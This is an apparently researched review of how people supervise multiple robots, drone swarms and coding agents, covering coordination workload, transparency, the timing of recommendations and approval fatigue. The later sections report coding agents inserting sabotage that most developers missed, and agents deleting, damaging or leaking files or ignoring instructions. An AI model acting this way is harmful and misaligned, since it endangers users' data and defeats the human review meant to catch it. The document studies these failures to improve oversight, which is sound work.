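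### Letting agents coordinate among themselves

If coordination takes up the operator's time, one remedy is to have the agents coordinate themselves. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* argues that the benefit should depend on how much of the operator's attention to each robot goes to coordinating it with the others. Coordination takes up nearly all of that attention in the box-pushing task. It takes up almost none when drones fly over separate stretches of coast, so better coordination there would save the operator little.

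Kaminka and Elmaliach tried this remedy on the problem of the stuck robot. Three small robot dogs walked in a triangle, with the operator steering the leader and the other two following. The experimenters disabled one of the followers, and the operator had to find it using only the robots' cameras. In one arrangement, eight operators steered the two working robots one at a time, leaving the other idle. In another, the robot not being steered also searched, starting from where the disabled robot should have been. This was faster for two of the three hiding places and slightly slower for the one furthest from the disabled robot's proper position. Having the robots search by themselves was fastest for one hiding place but slower for the other two. The best division of work therefore depended on how well the robots estimated their teammate's location.

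The same researchers also tested a simple display that showed each follower as a dot, placed by its angle and distance from the leader, so that the operator could tell at a glance if the triangle was breaking up. Operators had fewer failures with this display than with camera views alone. They did best with the dots and a single camera view on a course with an obstacle, and with the dots and all three views on an open course. One operator who had several serious failures with the single view on the open course admitted to not having looked at the dots at all. The differences between courses are tentative because each task had only seven to nine operators.

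In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (2010), Wang, Lewis and Chien automated coordination on a larger scale. Thirty pairs of people searched a simulated office building with 24 robots. Half the pairs set the robots' waypoints themselves. For the other half, the robots planned their own paths and shared them with nearby robots to avoid collisions and search different areas. The researchers chose to automate path planning because the robots' paths depend weakly on each other and because an earlier experiment had found it to be the hardest part of the job.

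Pairs of operators with automatic path planning found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3 for pairs who planned by hand. They found more because they covered more ground; the number of victims found per square metre was about the same. Pairs who planned by hand couldn't keep up with 24 robots. They gave about eight robots only one set of waypoints and about four none at all.

Automatic planning also gave operators more to look at. Victims passed out of a camera's view unmarked about 70 times per session, compared with 43 times under manual planning, and operators took 31 seconds instead of 19 to mark a victim after selecting a robot. An operator who turns to a robot that planned its own path must first work out where it is and what it is facing, which someone who had planned the path would already roughly know. In this case the extra coverage outweighed the delay, but it might not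 in a task where every missed sighting has serious consequences.

### One command for the whole group

Once agents can coordinate, the operator can command them as a group. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The paper examines a swarm of drones and ground vehicles that searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset and worked mainly from plans prepared in advance and ready-made tactics, such as surveying a building. The software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle navigated on its own. In an account by Oregon State University, Julie Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments.

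Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm turned these into a workload estimate every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts, 3.2 per cent exceeded the overload threshold. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. A model estimated the visual part of the workload because the headset left no room for an eye tracker.

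The result shows that one person can do this job, but it is weaker evidence of how many people could. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Other people changed batteries, monitored safety and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the exercise had put out of action. On the day with the most overload, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, but some were simulated and far fewer were active at most moments.

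Much of the overload that day came from the vehicles getting in each other's way. Important visitors were watching, and the team wanted to launch everything at once. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes the problem of launching a large swarm, with a full fleet of 183 vehicles, from a confined area. Blocked vehicles try to find a way out by themselves, and a commander would usually wait. This time the commander stepped in early with extra commands to get them moving. During the visit, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5 per cent afterwards. Stress probably contributed, because it can raise the estimates and the commander's own stress ratings were near the top of the scale.

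The next day, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks at once, and workload stayed mostly in the normal range. Simulated vehicles could not block each other. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it fits the idea that interdependence matters more than the number of vehicles. The longest spell of overload came that same day, before the large simulated launch, when the communications network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue commands through a system that had to be restarted repeatedly.

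In the final shift, both commanders worked at once and split the town and its agents between them. One reported a lower workload, but the other reported a higher one because the split meant telling the partner about possible conflicts and working out whose commands had caused what near the boundary.

Group command can also work when the group itself can't be commanded directly. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), 24 people used a robot as a sheepdog to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen in virtual reality. The animals stayed near each other and moved away from the robot. In one condition, people steered the robot with a joystick. In the other, they pressed a button to make it circle the flock to the left or right, drive the flock towards the pen, or stop. The robot then chose its own path, updating it as the flock's outline changed.

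With the buttons, people penned about 20 animals in 90 seconds, compared with about 10 with the joystick. Their average NASA-TLX workload was 9.66 with the buttons and 11.87 with the joystick, on a 21-point scale. Performance improved much more than workload did, perhaps because people still had to watch the flock and time their commands under the same deadline. All the flocks had 25 animals, so the experiment didn't test whether effort would stay the same with 250.

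An operator's workload can change even when the number of commands stays constant, because the operator may still have to watch the individual agents. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how workload responds when a swarm changes size during a mission, such as when robots fail or new ones join. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to say which colour it was and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 participants saw the number of drones change by at most two from one clip to the next. In the second, the other 18 saw changes of up to sixteen.

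After a small increase in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed, and after a small decrease they tended to rate it the same or higher. For instance, ten drones felt like more work to someone who had just watched twelve than to someone who had just watched eight. The researchers suggest that the effort of a harder clip carries over to the next one, and that gradual increases help people adjust. Small changes had little effect on accuracy.

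When the number of drones changed by eight or more, the effect on workload ratings faded, while accuracy fell after large increases and rose slightly after large decreases. Hunt and colleagues propose that a big change gives people a mental reset. However, they had formally hypothesized that larger changes would move workload ratings further from the baseline, and the ratings moved closer to it. The reset explanation is plausible but still needs its own test. The task also involved only watching, whereas an operator in the field would spend more time giving instructions and dealing with new problems.

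### What group command gives up

An operator can command a group to do only what its agents can already do together. Sycara and Lewis describe two ways to build such a group. In the first, software assigns roles to the agents and shares each agent's plans with the others. This allows detailed teamwork, but the agents have to exchange so many messages that a very large group becomes too slow. In the second, each robot follows a few simple rules about its neighbours, such as keeping a fixed distance and matching their speed. This works at any size, but the designers build the group's behaviour into the rules, so an operator has few ways to make the swarm do something they did not foresee, beyond simple orders such as moving all the robots to another area.

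The shepherding experiment shows this on a small scale. When the animals didn't keep close together, the flock sometimes split, and the robot had no command for handling separate groups. One participant asked for extra robots to round up the strays, and another wanted to adjust how closely the robot circled the flock. The buttons had doubled the average score, but ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and fourteen wanted a combination of the two.

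The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell ran into the same limit with far more at stake. The software that assigned vehicles to tactics did not distinguish between real and simulated ones. On one shift, the commander had to launch only simulated drones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people in the launch area. No group command could do this, so the commander selected vehicles one by one, and later reported feeling "red lined" at such times. Both commanders said that selecting vehicles by hand added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. Some targets also required several vehicles to arrive at the same moment, which made positioning them harder. In Sycara and Lewis's terms, an O(1) task had become O(n), and in places O(>n), while the swarm was already in the field.

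Giving people a few general ways to influence a swarm recovers some of the lost flexibility. Sycara and Lewis report a 2012 experiment in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. Participants could either select a group of robots and change its behaviour, or place beacons that influenced nearby robots. A program written for the task outperformed people using either method in open terrain, but people who selected groups outperformed the program in terrain with more obstacles and walls.

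More recent systems are designed to let a group of robots solve more problems without the operator. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with formal rules about the order in which robots may act. The language model proposes steps for a new task, the rules exclude forbidden sequences, and a scheduler assigns the steps to robots. In a simulated accident at a chemical plant, one operator supervised 40 robots of five kinds for 11 minutes. The system planned to smother a gas fire with a metal mesh, but switched to water after a drone had searched for two minutes without finding one. Compared with earlier planning systems, it reduced operator interventions by 77 per cent and physiological stress by 49 per cent.

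This is an advance on swarms with fixed behaviour, because nobody had to specify in advance what to do if the mesh was missing. The operator still had a lot to do, making 140 inputs during the mission, or about one every five seconds. Most of these inputs identified or confirmed things the robots had seen. The emergencies were all of four familiar types: fires, casualties, leaks and broken equipment. An emergency for which the system had no rules would have been a harder test of whether the operator could redirect the group.

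## When the operator cannot tell what an agent is doing

Coordination demand measures the time an operator spends coordinating agents with each other. Operators may also have to coordinate their own work with an agent's, because they do part of the same job. Suppose the operator in the coast search steers one drone into a cave by hand while the other three search on their own. If one of those three reroutes to the same cave, two drones will search the cave and a beach will go unsearched. The operator can prevent this only if they learn of the new route soon enough.

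### A silent agent that made no mistakes

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) set out to show in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* that more autonomy can make a team worse even when the agent is competent. Each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology worked with one software agent in a simulated building with nine rooms. The student and the agent each moved a figure around the building, and together had to deliver coloured blocks to a drop-off area in a set order. They could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in.

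The agent never made a mistake and remembered everything it had seen. The researchers designed it this way to rule out operators' excessive trust in it as an explanation for any failures. It reported when it had finished a task, and nothing else.

Every student worked at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, they directed each of the agent's steps, such as going to a room or picking up a block. At the next level, one command covered several steps, but the student still made all the decisions. At the third level, the student could tell the agent to find a certain colour, and it chose which rooms to search. Under full autonomy, the student told the agent to achieve the goal, and it decided everything else, including which block to fetch next.

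As autonomy increased, the students gave fewer commands and ranked the agent as less demanding to work with, but they also ranked themselves as less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Under full autonomy, the agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often than at any other level, and the two spent the most time carrying blocks of the same colour, which was wasted effort. Students lost only ten blocks in total, five of them under full autonomy and three at the lowest level. The researchers attribute the losses at the lowest level to high workload and those under full autonomy to opacity.

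Sixty-three per cent of the students chose delegated search as the best-performing team, and 17 per cent chose full autonomy. The students also preferred delegated search for another game. Some said they could anticipate the agent, and one described it as "automatic, but still have control".

The evidence on speed is much weaker. Average completion times were longer under full autonomy, but the differences between levels were not significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while an error such as fetching the same colour might add 30. The researchers note that full autonomy was not the fastest level for 83 per cent of students (20). If all four levels were equally fast, chance alone would give 75 per cent (18).

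Some of the errors also follow from the experiment's design. The agent could choose a colour only under full autonomy, so work was unlikely to be duplicated at the other levels. Full autonomy took away both control and information, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The task was simple, and the researchers made the agent silent on purpose, although they argue that many real systems are just as opaque.

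Students ranked full autonomy as the least demanding level, so the experiment does not show that total workload rose again there. Commanding the agent became easier, and the difficulty shifted to working out what it was doing. When students failed to work this out, the result was a blocked doorway or a duplicated block. They did not necessarily feel any busier, so a questionnaire about effort could easily miss these failures.

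The agent spent much less time idle as autonomy increased, but the number of rooms entered and blocks delivered hardly changed. This would have counted as an improvement under Olsen and Wood's measure of fan-out, the average number of robots moving at any moment.

### Designing agents to work with people

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out in detail the same group's remedy, a design method called coactive design. Designers using it work out how people and machines will depend on each other before deciding what to automate. Agents then need three properties. Observability means others can see the relevant parts of an agent's status and of what it knows about the task, the team and its surroundings. Predictability means others can rely on its actions when they plan their own. Directability means others can influence what it does, by a command, a suggestion or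 a warning.

In the coast search, a drone could show the next few legs of its route on the operator's map. This would make its position observable and its next moves predictable. If the operator could drag one of those legs away from the cave, the drone would be directable too.

The designer makes a table to find out which of these features a system needs. The rows list the steps of the task and the abilities each step requires. The columns list possible divisions of the work, with one party performing the step and another supporting it. For each step, the designer judges how reliably the performer could manage alone, and whether the supporter could make the result possible, more reliable or more efficient. For example, if a robot sometimes mistakes tall grass for a rock and a person can tell the difference, the person needs to see the obstacle and the robot needs a way to receive the person's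 answer.

The method covers both help that a team needs, which Johnson and colleagues call hard interdependence, and help that it could do without, which they call soft interdependence. A robot that cannot open a door has a hard dependence on someone who can. Soft interdependence includes useful but optional help, such as a colleague mentioning that it has started to rain.

*RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a follow-up to the block experiment that looked at how people handle soft interdependence. Twelve people did the block task in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 per cent of what they said concerned where blocks were or how far someone had got. None of this was strictly necessary, since a team can finish by searching every room. When the required order of colours became more complex, people tried to coordinate more often, and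 progress updates became the main subject, ahead of room contents and task assignment.

The silent agent of 2012 left out most of the information that people in the follow-up chose to share. The follow-up shows that people often share such information, but it does not report whether teams that shared more of it finished sooner.

The group also used coactive design in a 2013 DARPA contest in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. An operator can recognise a hose at a glance, so the group did not try to automate that step. Signals took at least half a second to arrive, so the operator could do little to help the robot balance, and the group put a lot of work into making it walk reliably by itself.

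Grasping the hose was harder to assign. The group first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it from start to finish. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to. Next, they had the script pause before each step and show what the robot was about to do. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could only abort and write a new script. The final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

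In the five hose runs of the contest, half of the 50 scripts needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight failures. The group's entry won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging, but a contest cannot isolate the effect of a design method, because the teams also differed in their walking software and in many other ways.

The system also took a lot of attention. In an average hose run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check them, made seven corrections and changed the viewpoint 34 times. These runs involved one robot and lasted up to half an hour. An operator with four such robots would probably have to skip many of those checks.

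### Does more information help?

Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, returned to the block task with an agent that sent messages. Sixteen people each played two games with it. In both games, the agent reported what it saw and did, and it used the messages it received, for instance by not searching a room that the person had said they would search. In one game it also explained its actions, such as saying that it was going to a certain room to look for an orange block.

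Teams took about as long with the agent's explanations (596 seconds on average) as without them (593 seconds, p = 0.95). But people rated their understanding of what the agent was doing higher with explanations, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.1 without. Fifteen of the sixteen thought the agent with explanations gave the right amount of information, while ten thought the other agent gave too little.

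Harbers and colleagues suggest that people may have spent as much time reading the explanations as they saved by coordinating better. They had made the figures move slowly to give people time to read and think, so reading could be a greater disadvantage in a faster task. The explanations may also have added little because people could usually guess the agent's purpose from its actions. Since the agent reported its actions in both games, the experiment tested whether giving reasons helps once people can already see what the agent is doing. It did not compare an opaque agent with a transparent one.

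Sharing information about the person's goals had a similar result. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), an agent inferred its human teammate's goals. It shared these inferences automatically with some participants, only on request with others, and not at all with a third group. Sharing them improved how people perceived the collaboration but did not significantly improve task performance or overall satisfaction.

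*The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload* reports that greater transparency lowered workload and improved both situation awareness and performance. The paper's two experiments used an assistant that helps to assign unmanned vehicles and a system that holds a ship in position. The transparency result came from the second experiment. In the first, people reported higher mental workload and had poorer situation awareness when they worked with more agents. Their situation awareness was also poorer when the agents were of different types.

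These results contradict the idea that transparency always takes up as much attention as it frees. However, the second experiment varied the type of agent, not the number, so it does not show whether the benefit lasts when each additional agent adds more to read.

Information also helps little if operators don't look at it. In the four-drone experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants corrected the fewest mistakes under veto, when nothing required them to open the cases that the drones had filed. They rated consent, which made them confirm each case, as most effective, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7 for veto, but the difference was not significant. This resembles the students' preference for delegated search over full autonomy.

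The wording of a message may also matter. In the advice condition, participants read that a drone "thinks" a target is an enemy, while in the consent condition they read that it had "marked" the target as one. The drones were equally reliable in both conditions and never gave reasons. Participants took the most photographs of their own in the advice condition, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust. They suggest that "thinks" made people wonder why the drone thought so. The evidence is weak because the overall test for differences in trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06) and the number of photographs also depends on how much spare time participants had.

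### The cost of keeping up to date

Reading status messages takes time. Suppose an operator has seven drones, each of which needs 20 seconds of help every 200 seconds, as in the earlier example. Suppose each drone also posts a status message every 50 seconds, and each message takes two seconds to read. Reading them all takes eight seconds per drone in each 200-second cycle, so it saves time only if it shortens the 20 seconds of help by more than eight seconds.

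| What the operator does | Time per drone in each 200-second cycle | Utilisation with seven drones |
|---|---|---|
| Reads no messages | 20 s | 70% |
| Reads every message, but interactions stay the same length | 28 s | 98% |
| Reads every message, and interactions take half as long | 18 s | 63% |
| Reads one message before each interaction, and interactions take half as long | 12 s | 42% |

Reading only before an interaction is the least demanding option in the table, but it suits drones that work independently. An operator steering a drone into a cave needs to know that a second drone is heading there before it arrives, even if the second drone has not asked for help. The more closely the operator and the agents depend on each other, the more often the operator needs an update.

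Martijn IJtsma and Salvatore Hargis of Ohio State University examined this trade-off in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination*. They criticise coactive design for not treating coordination as work in its own right and for relying on a static table. The table can record that the operator needs to see a robot's planned path, but not how often, or what happens when both parties are busy. They instead propose linking each task in a network to the information it uses and produces, and simulating how that information goes out of date.

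One study simulated a ground robot and a remote operator crossing the debris of an earthquake-damaged nuclear plant. Across 135 runs, it varied how far ahead the pair could map obstacles and plan, from 2.5 to 20 metres, and how old the planned path could be before someone had to update it. It counted how often the operator or the robot used information that the other had last updated.

With too few updates, the robot followed an outdated path into unsafe ground. Unnecessary updates added work and brought little benefit. Planning further ahead reduced the number of updates needed, because each plan stayed valid for longer. IJtsma and Hargis point out that planning further ahead may also take more mental effort each time, so fewer updates do not necessarily mean less workload.

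The network also estimated how the need for coordination depends on the way the operator and the robot divide three jobs: planning the path, mapping obstacles, and working out the robot's position and direction. The expected need was highest when the operator did only the planning and the robot did the other two. It was lowest when the operator did all three, or did the mapping and positioning and left the planning to the robot. Automating two of the three jobs could therefore leave the operator with fewer tasks but more coordination than automating none.

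No people took part in the simulation, and the simulated operator and robot did every job instantly and without mistakes. The results therefore show how much information the two had to exchange, not how hard a person would find that exchange. A real operator would take time to read each update and might misunderstand it.

IJtsma and Hargis suggest displays that show how old information is or how long a plan will remain valid. For a drone, this could be a countdown to when its wind map becomes too old to rely on. Perkins and colleagues found that fan-out falls when operators misjudge how long they can leave a robot alone, and a countdown might correct this with a single number instead of a stream of messages. But it would have to be updated whenever conditions changed, because an operator who trusted an outdated countdown would leave the robot alone for too long.

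## Recommendations, alerts and approval requests as new work

Operators only have to read a status message, but they also have to judge whether a recommendation, alert or approval request is right and respond to it. An aid that takes over part of a job therefore adds a small task each time it produces a recommendation, alert or request.

Suppose the operator in the coast search needs 20 seconds to classify an object in a drone's picture. The drone now suggests an answer, and nine out of ten suggestions are right. If the operator can check a suggestion in 5 seconds and classifies the object from scratch only when the suggestion is wrong, the average time per picture is

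5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 seconds

The aid saves time as long as checking a suggestion takes less than the unaided time multiplied by the share of suggestions that are right, which here is 18 seconds. If the operator has to study the picture as carefully as before to check the suggestion, checking takes about 20 seconds and the suggestion saves nothing. This may be why advice brought no significant relief in the Aptima experiment. If the suggestion also interrupts work on another drone, and the operator needs 10 seconds to resume it, the time needed rises from 7 seconds to 17.

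Some aids also create tasks that the operator would otherwise never have done, such as improving a schedule that already works. The aid cannot save time on these tasks, because the operator would have spent none on them without it. They are worth doing only if the better result justifies the attention they take away from the agents.

### Scheduling advice for four drones

The 2008 experiment behind the wait-time formula tested an aid of this kind. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones assigned to destroy targets within set time windows. Nine of the participants were serving officers or in officer training, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in the field. The drones flew their routes on their own. The participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat on the route, and answered questions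 from a simulated commander as a secondary task. After at least an hour and a half of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and the other with thirteen.

The experiment compared four levels of decision support, with three people at each level:

- **Table:** the schedule appeared as text, with a column showing the next action due for each drone.
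- **Timeline:** the same information appeared as coloured bars, so people could see clashes between drones at a glance.
- **Timeline with recommendations:** the computer also looked for future periods in which several drones would need the operator at once, highlighted them, and suggested moving a target's time window.
- **Timeline with automatic firing:** the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

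Acting on a recommendation could create more work. The participant had to request the new time window from a simulated authority, which might refuse, and had to wait five seconds for the answer before requesting another. Moving one window usually also changed when the drone would reach its later targets. The computer accounted for only one clash at a time, so resolving one sometimes created another.

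Once people had selected a drone with a problem, they dealt with it significantly faster with recommendations or automatic firing than with the table or the plain timeline. But in the busier session, drones spent longer in the queue with recommendations than with automatic firing, and about as long as with only the table. Cummings and Mitchell traced this to the requests for new time windows. Whenever people with recommendations had nothing else to do, they fixated on removing predicted clashes from the schedule. They lost track of what the drones were doing, and several difficult changes of plan piled up late in the session.

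Across all four levels, unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Waiting time here includes the time a drone spent receiving help. In the busier session, the delays cut predicted capacity least with automatic firing, by 36 per cent, and by up to 67 per cent with other kinds of support. Even with automatic firing, people failed to notice some drones that needed a new route.

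With only three people at each level, one person who liked perfecting schedules could have shifted the result considerably. The fairest test of the recommendations is to compare them with the plain timeline, since the displays were otherwise the same. In the busier session, the difference in queueing between these two was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). The experimenters also inferred that a participant had not noticed a problem if they were doing nothing else at the time, but someone who had seen the problem and was thinking about it without touching the controls would have looked the same. Fixation on the schedule plausibly explains the long queues, and the record of requests supports this explanation, but the experiment is too small to show how often such advice has this effect.

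### How often a planner should prompt

A planner that keeps finding better plans could prompt the operator to review one every few seconds. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) tested how often the planner should prompt the operator. Each of the 31 participants supervised two scouting drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat, which searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves. The operator identified targets, approved missile launches, added areas to search and decided which plan the vehicles should follow.

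The planner could typically produce a better plan every ten seconds. The experimenters held these plans back and prompted the operator with a flashing button and a sound every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, in three ten-minute sessions. The operator could then accept the new plan, modify it or keep the old one.

Only nine of the 31 people followed the instruction to review the plans whenever prompted. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them some of the time. The nine performed significantly better, and the published analysis covers only that group. They changed about 30 per cent of the plans they reviewed.

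To test whether this was worth the effort, the researchers compared the nine operators with one who immediately accepted every plan and never added a search area. The nine searched up to 30 per cent more of the area and found up to 50 per cent more targets. Their judgement made no measurable difference to tracking or destroying targets, which the planner already handled well by following clear rules. Operators' time was therefore better spent deciding where to search than deciding how to follow targets already found.

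The nine operators searched less of the area and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every two minutes. They did about as well at two minutes as at 45 seconds, so reviewing far fewer plans did not worsen either result. Their utilisation, a measure of how busy they were, averaged 44 per cent and did not differ significantly between the intervals. But it excluded time spent monitoring, which frequent prompts may interrupt.

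Some of the loss at 30 seconds may have come from the frequent new plans themselves, not only from operator workload. The vehicles searched when they had no other task, and frequent new plans gave them other tasks sooner. The operator who accepted everything also covered less ground when prompts were frequent, despite having almost nothing to think about. The overall tests for an effect of the interval were also not significant, so the differences between individual intervals are less certain.

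Twenty-two people did not follow the schedule of prompts. Those who did tended to have played more video games and had no military experience, while the participants with military experience had negative attitudes to unmanned vehicles. A design that relies on the operator to evaluate every recommendation may suit only a minority of operators.

### Supervising several coding agents

Software developers now face similar demands from coding agents, which are programs that write, run and test code from instructions in ordinary language. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several agent sessions at once. The most common setup was three sessions, reported by eight of the 14. The maximum number each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who gave small, separate problems to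 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, participants estimated that 45 per cent of their coding involved parallel sessions.

Most of the 14 developers had started running extra sessions to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for one agent, so they spent that time supervising instead. One developer who ran five or six agents described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it. All 14 reported that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but developers missed these most consistently and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. By the time another developer returned to the first agent, they could not remember what they had told it.

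Eleven of the 14 developers divided the work so that agents would not change each other's output. One of the 14 had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Long and colleagues then built a supervision tool, also called ParallelPilot, that runs alongside the coding agents. Before work starts, it identifies tasks that would change the same file or that depend on each other, and proposes an order. While the agents work, it summarises what each has done. It also has a dashboard that shows which agents are running, which have finished and which need an answer, along with the question each is asking. The developer still answers in the agent's own window.

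In the trial, 16 people from the same company had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the tool and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. Half used the tool first. All had tried parallel sessions before, but 15 were beginners or only somewhat experienced. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
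| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 (difference not significant) |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 (difference not significant) |

Tasks completed per minute rose by 63 per cent. People also found tracking easier, even though they were supervising about one more agent at the peak, so the tool reduced one part of their workload. It may have succeeded where the 2008 scheduling recommendations failed because it directed attention to agents that were already waiting, whereas the recommendations drew attention to clashes that might never matter.

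Participants' comments suggest why control did not improve to the same extent. A developer who knows that an agent has stopped may still not know whether its approach is right. Some people said checking each session by hand had helped them remember what the agents were doing, and that they lost this when the tool kept track for them. One called it "giving up my internal representation". Another said they tended to keep moving forward and were less likely to inspect an agent's work in depth. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

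With 16 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement in perceived control. It also left out much of the work for which control matters, since nobody had to review code or merge the agents' changes into a shared project. The researchers checked only lightly that the code contained the reported changes. A full review of the additional tasks might have used up some of the time saved. However, the trial may have understated the tool's benefit, because six of the eight people who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned from it when working without it.

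Surveys and interviews suggest that this kind of supervision is becoming part of ordinary jobs. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic report shifting towards higher-level work managing AI systems. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) studied 1,488 US workers across large companies for the consulting firm BCG. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using AI tools too much or monitoring them constantly, and reports that it can increase errors, decision overload and people's intention to quit. Because the term covers heavy use as well as constant monitoring, the findings do not isolate the workload of supervising agents. Someone who asks a chatbot questions all day may be just as tired as someone who supervises three coding agents, but would need a different remedy.

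### Approval by habit

Many coding agents ask permission before they change a file or run a command. This is management by consent, and it works only if the operator considers each request. If an agent makes 100 requests in an afternoon, reviewing them takes 33 minutes at 20 seconds each, but just over three minutes at two seconds each. If 99 of the requests are harmless, an operator who barely reads them will usually get the same result as one who reads them carefully. Researchers call the resulting loss of attention approval fatigue.

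The amount of text agents produce makes careful checking harder still. Measurements cited by Long and colleagues imply that a coding agent writes roughly six to nine times as fast as an adult reads. An operator with three agents writing continuously could read only about a twentieth of their output, even without pausing to think.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of ways this could happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once". In 31, the request lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving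 it allows whatever the script contains.

These numbers don't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely publish a report when they refuse a request and prevent the damage. Wrong actions or ignored instructions by the language model, and weak safeguards in the software around it, also contributed to more of the reports than user review did.

Repeated approvals may also be a misleading guide to what the operator wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. People's decisions depended on the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. How closely they checked also depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference,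 because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A person who allows ten file changes in a hurry may not want the agent to make every later change without asking.

Alerts can fail in the same way. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Explicit warnings appear to have helped, but 56 per cent of those who received them still accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not dwelt on the alerts.

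Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. Testing cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so someone has to supervise it while it works, usually a user who is also trying to get their own task done. To judge a request properly, the user needs expert knowledge of the task and has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done. Under this load, people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says.

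Mitchell and colleagues add that people who leave the work to agents lose practice in the skills they need to check it, an effect they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers train agents on people's responses and so reinforce the effects of poor supervision. The argument extends Bainbridge's point about the loss of manual skill to the loss of judgement. A developer who mostly approves an agent's code may lose the ability to judge its quality, and new developers may never acquire that ability.

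Their paper is a position paper, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Several sources document that people approve requests without much thought. The evidence that supervising agents erodes skill is more indirect, since much of it comes from other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Sending people fewer requests should bring quick relief if the main problem is fatigue. But if they are losing skill, they also need regular practice at the task itself, and fewer requests could even reduce the practice they get.

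### Fewer and better-grouped requests

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long, complex sequences of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, and lists batch review as one option. Batching helps because the operator has to recall what the agent was doing only once per batch. If recalling this takes 15 seconds and judging each request takes 5, ten separate requests take 200 seconds, while a batch of ten takes 65.

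Grouping approval requests delays the operator's review. Either the agent waits until the group is complete, or it goes ahead and the operator reviews actions that have already happened. Developers can often let the agent go ahead because they can restore an earlier version of a file. A drone that needs permission to descend towards a person in the water can't wait for nine other requests to arrive.

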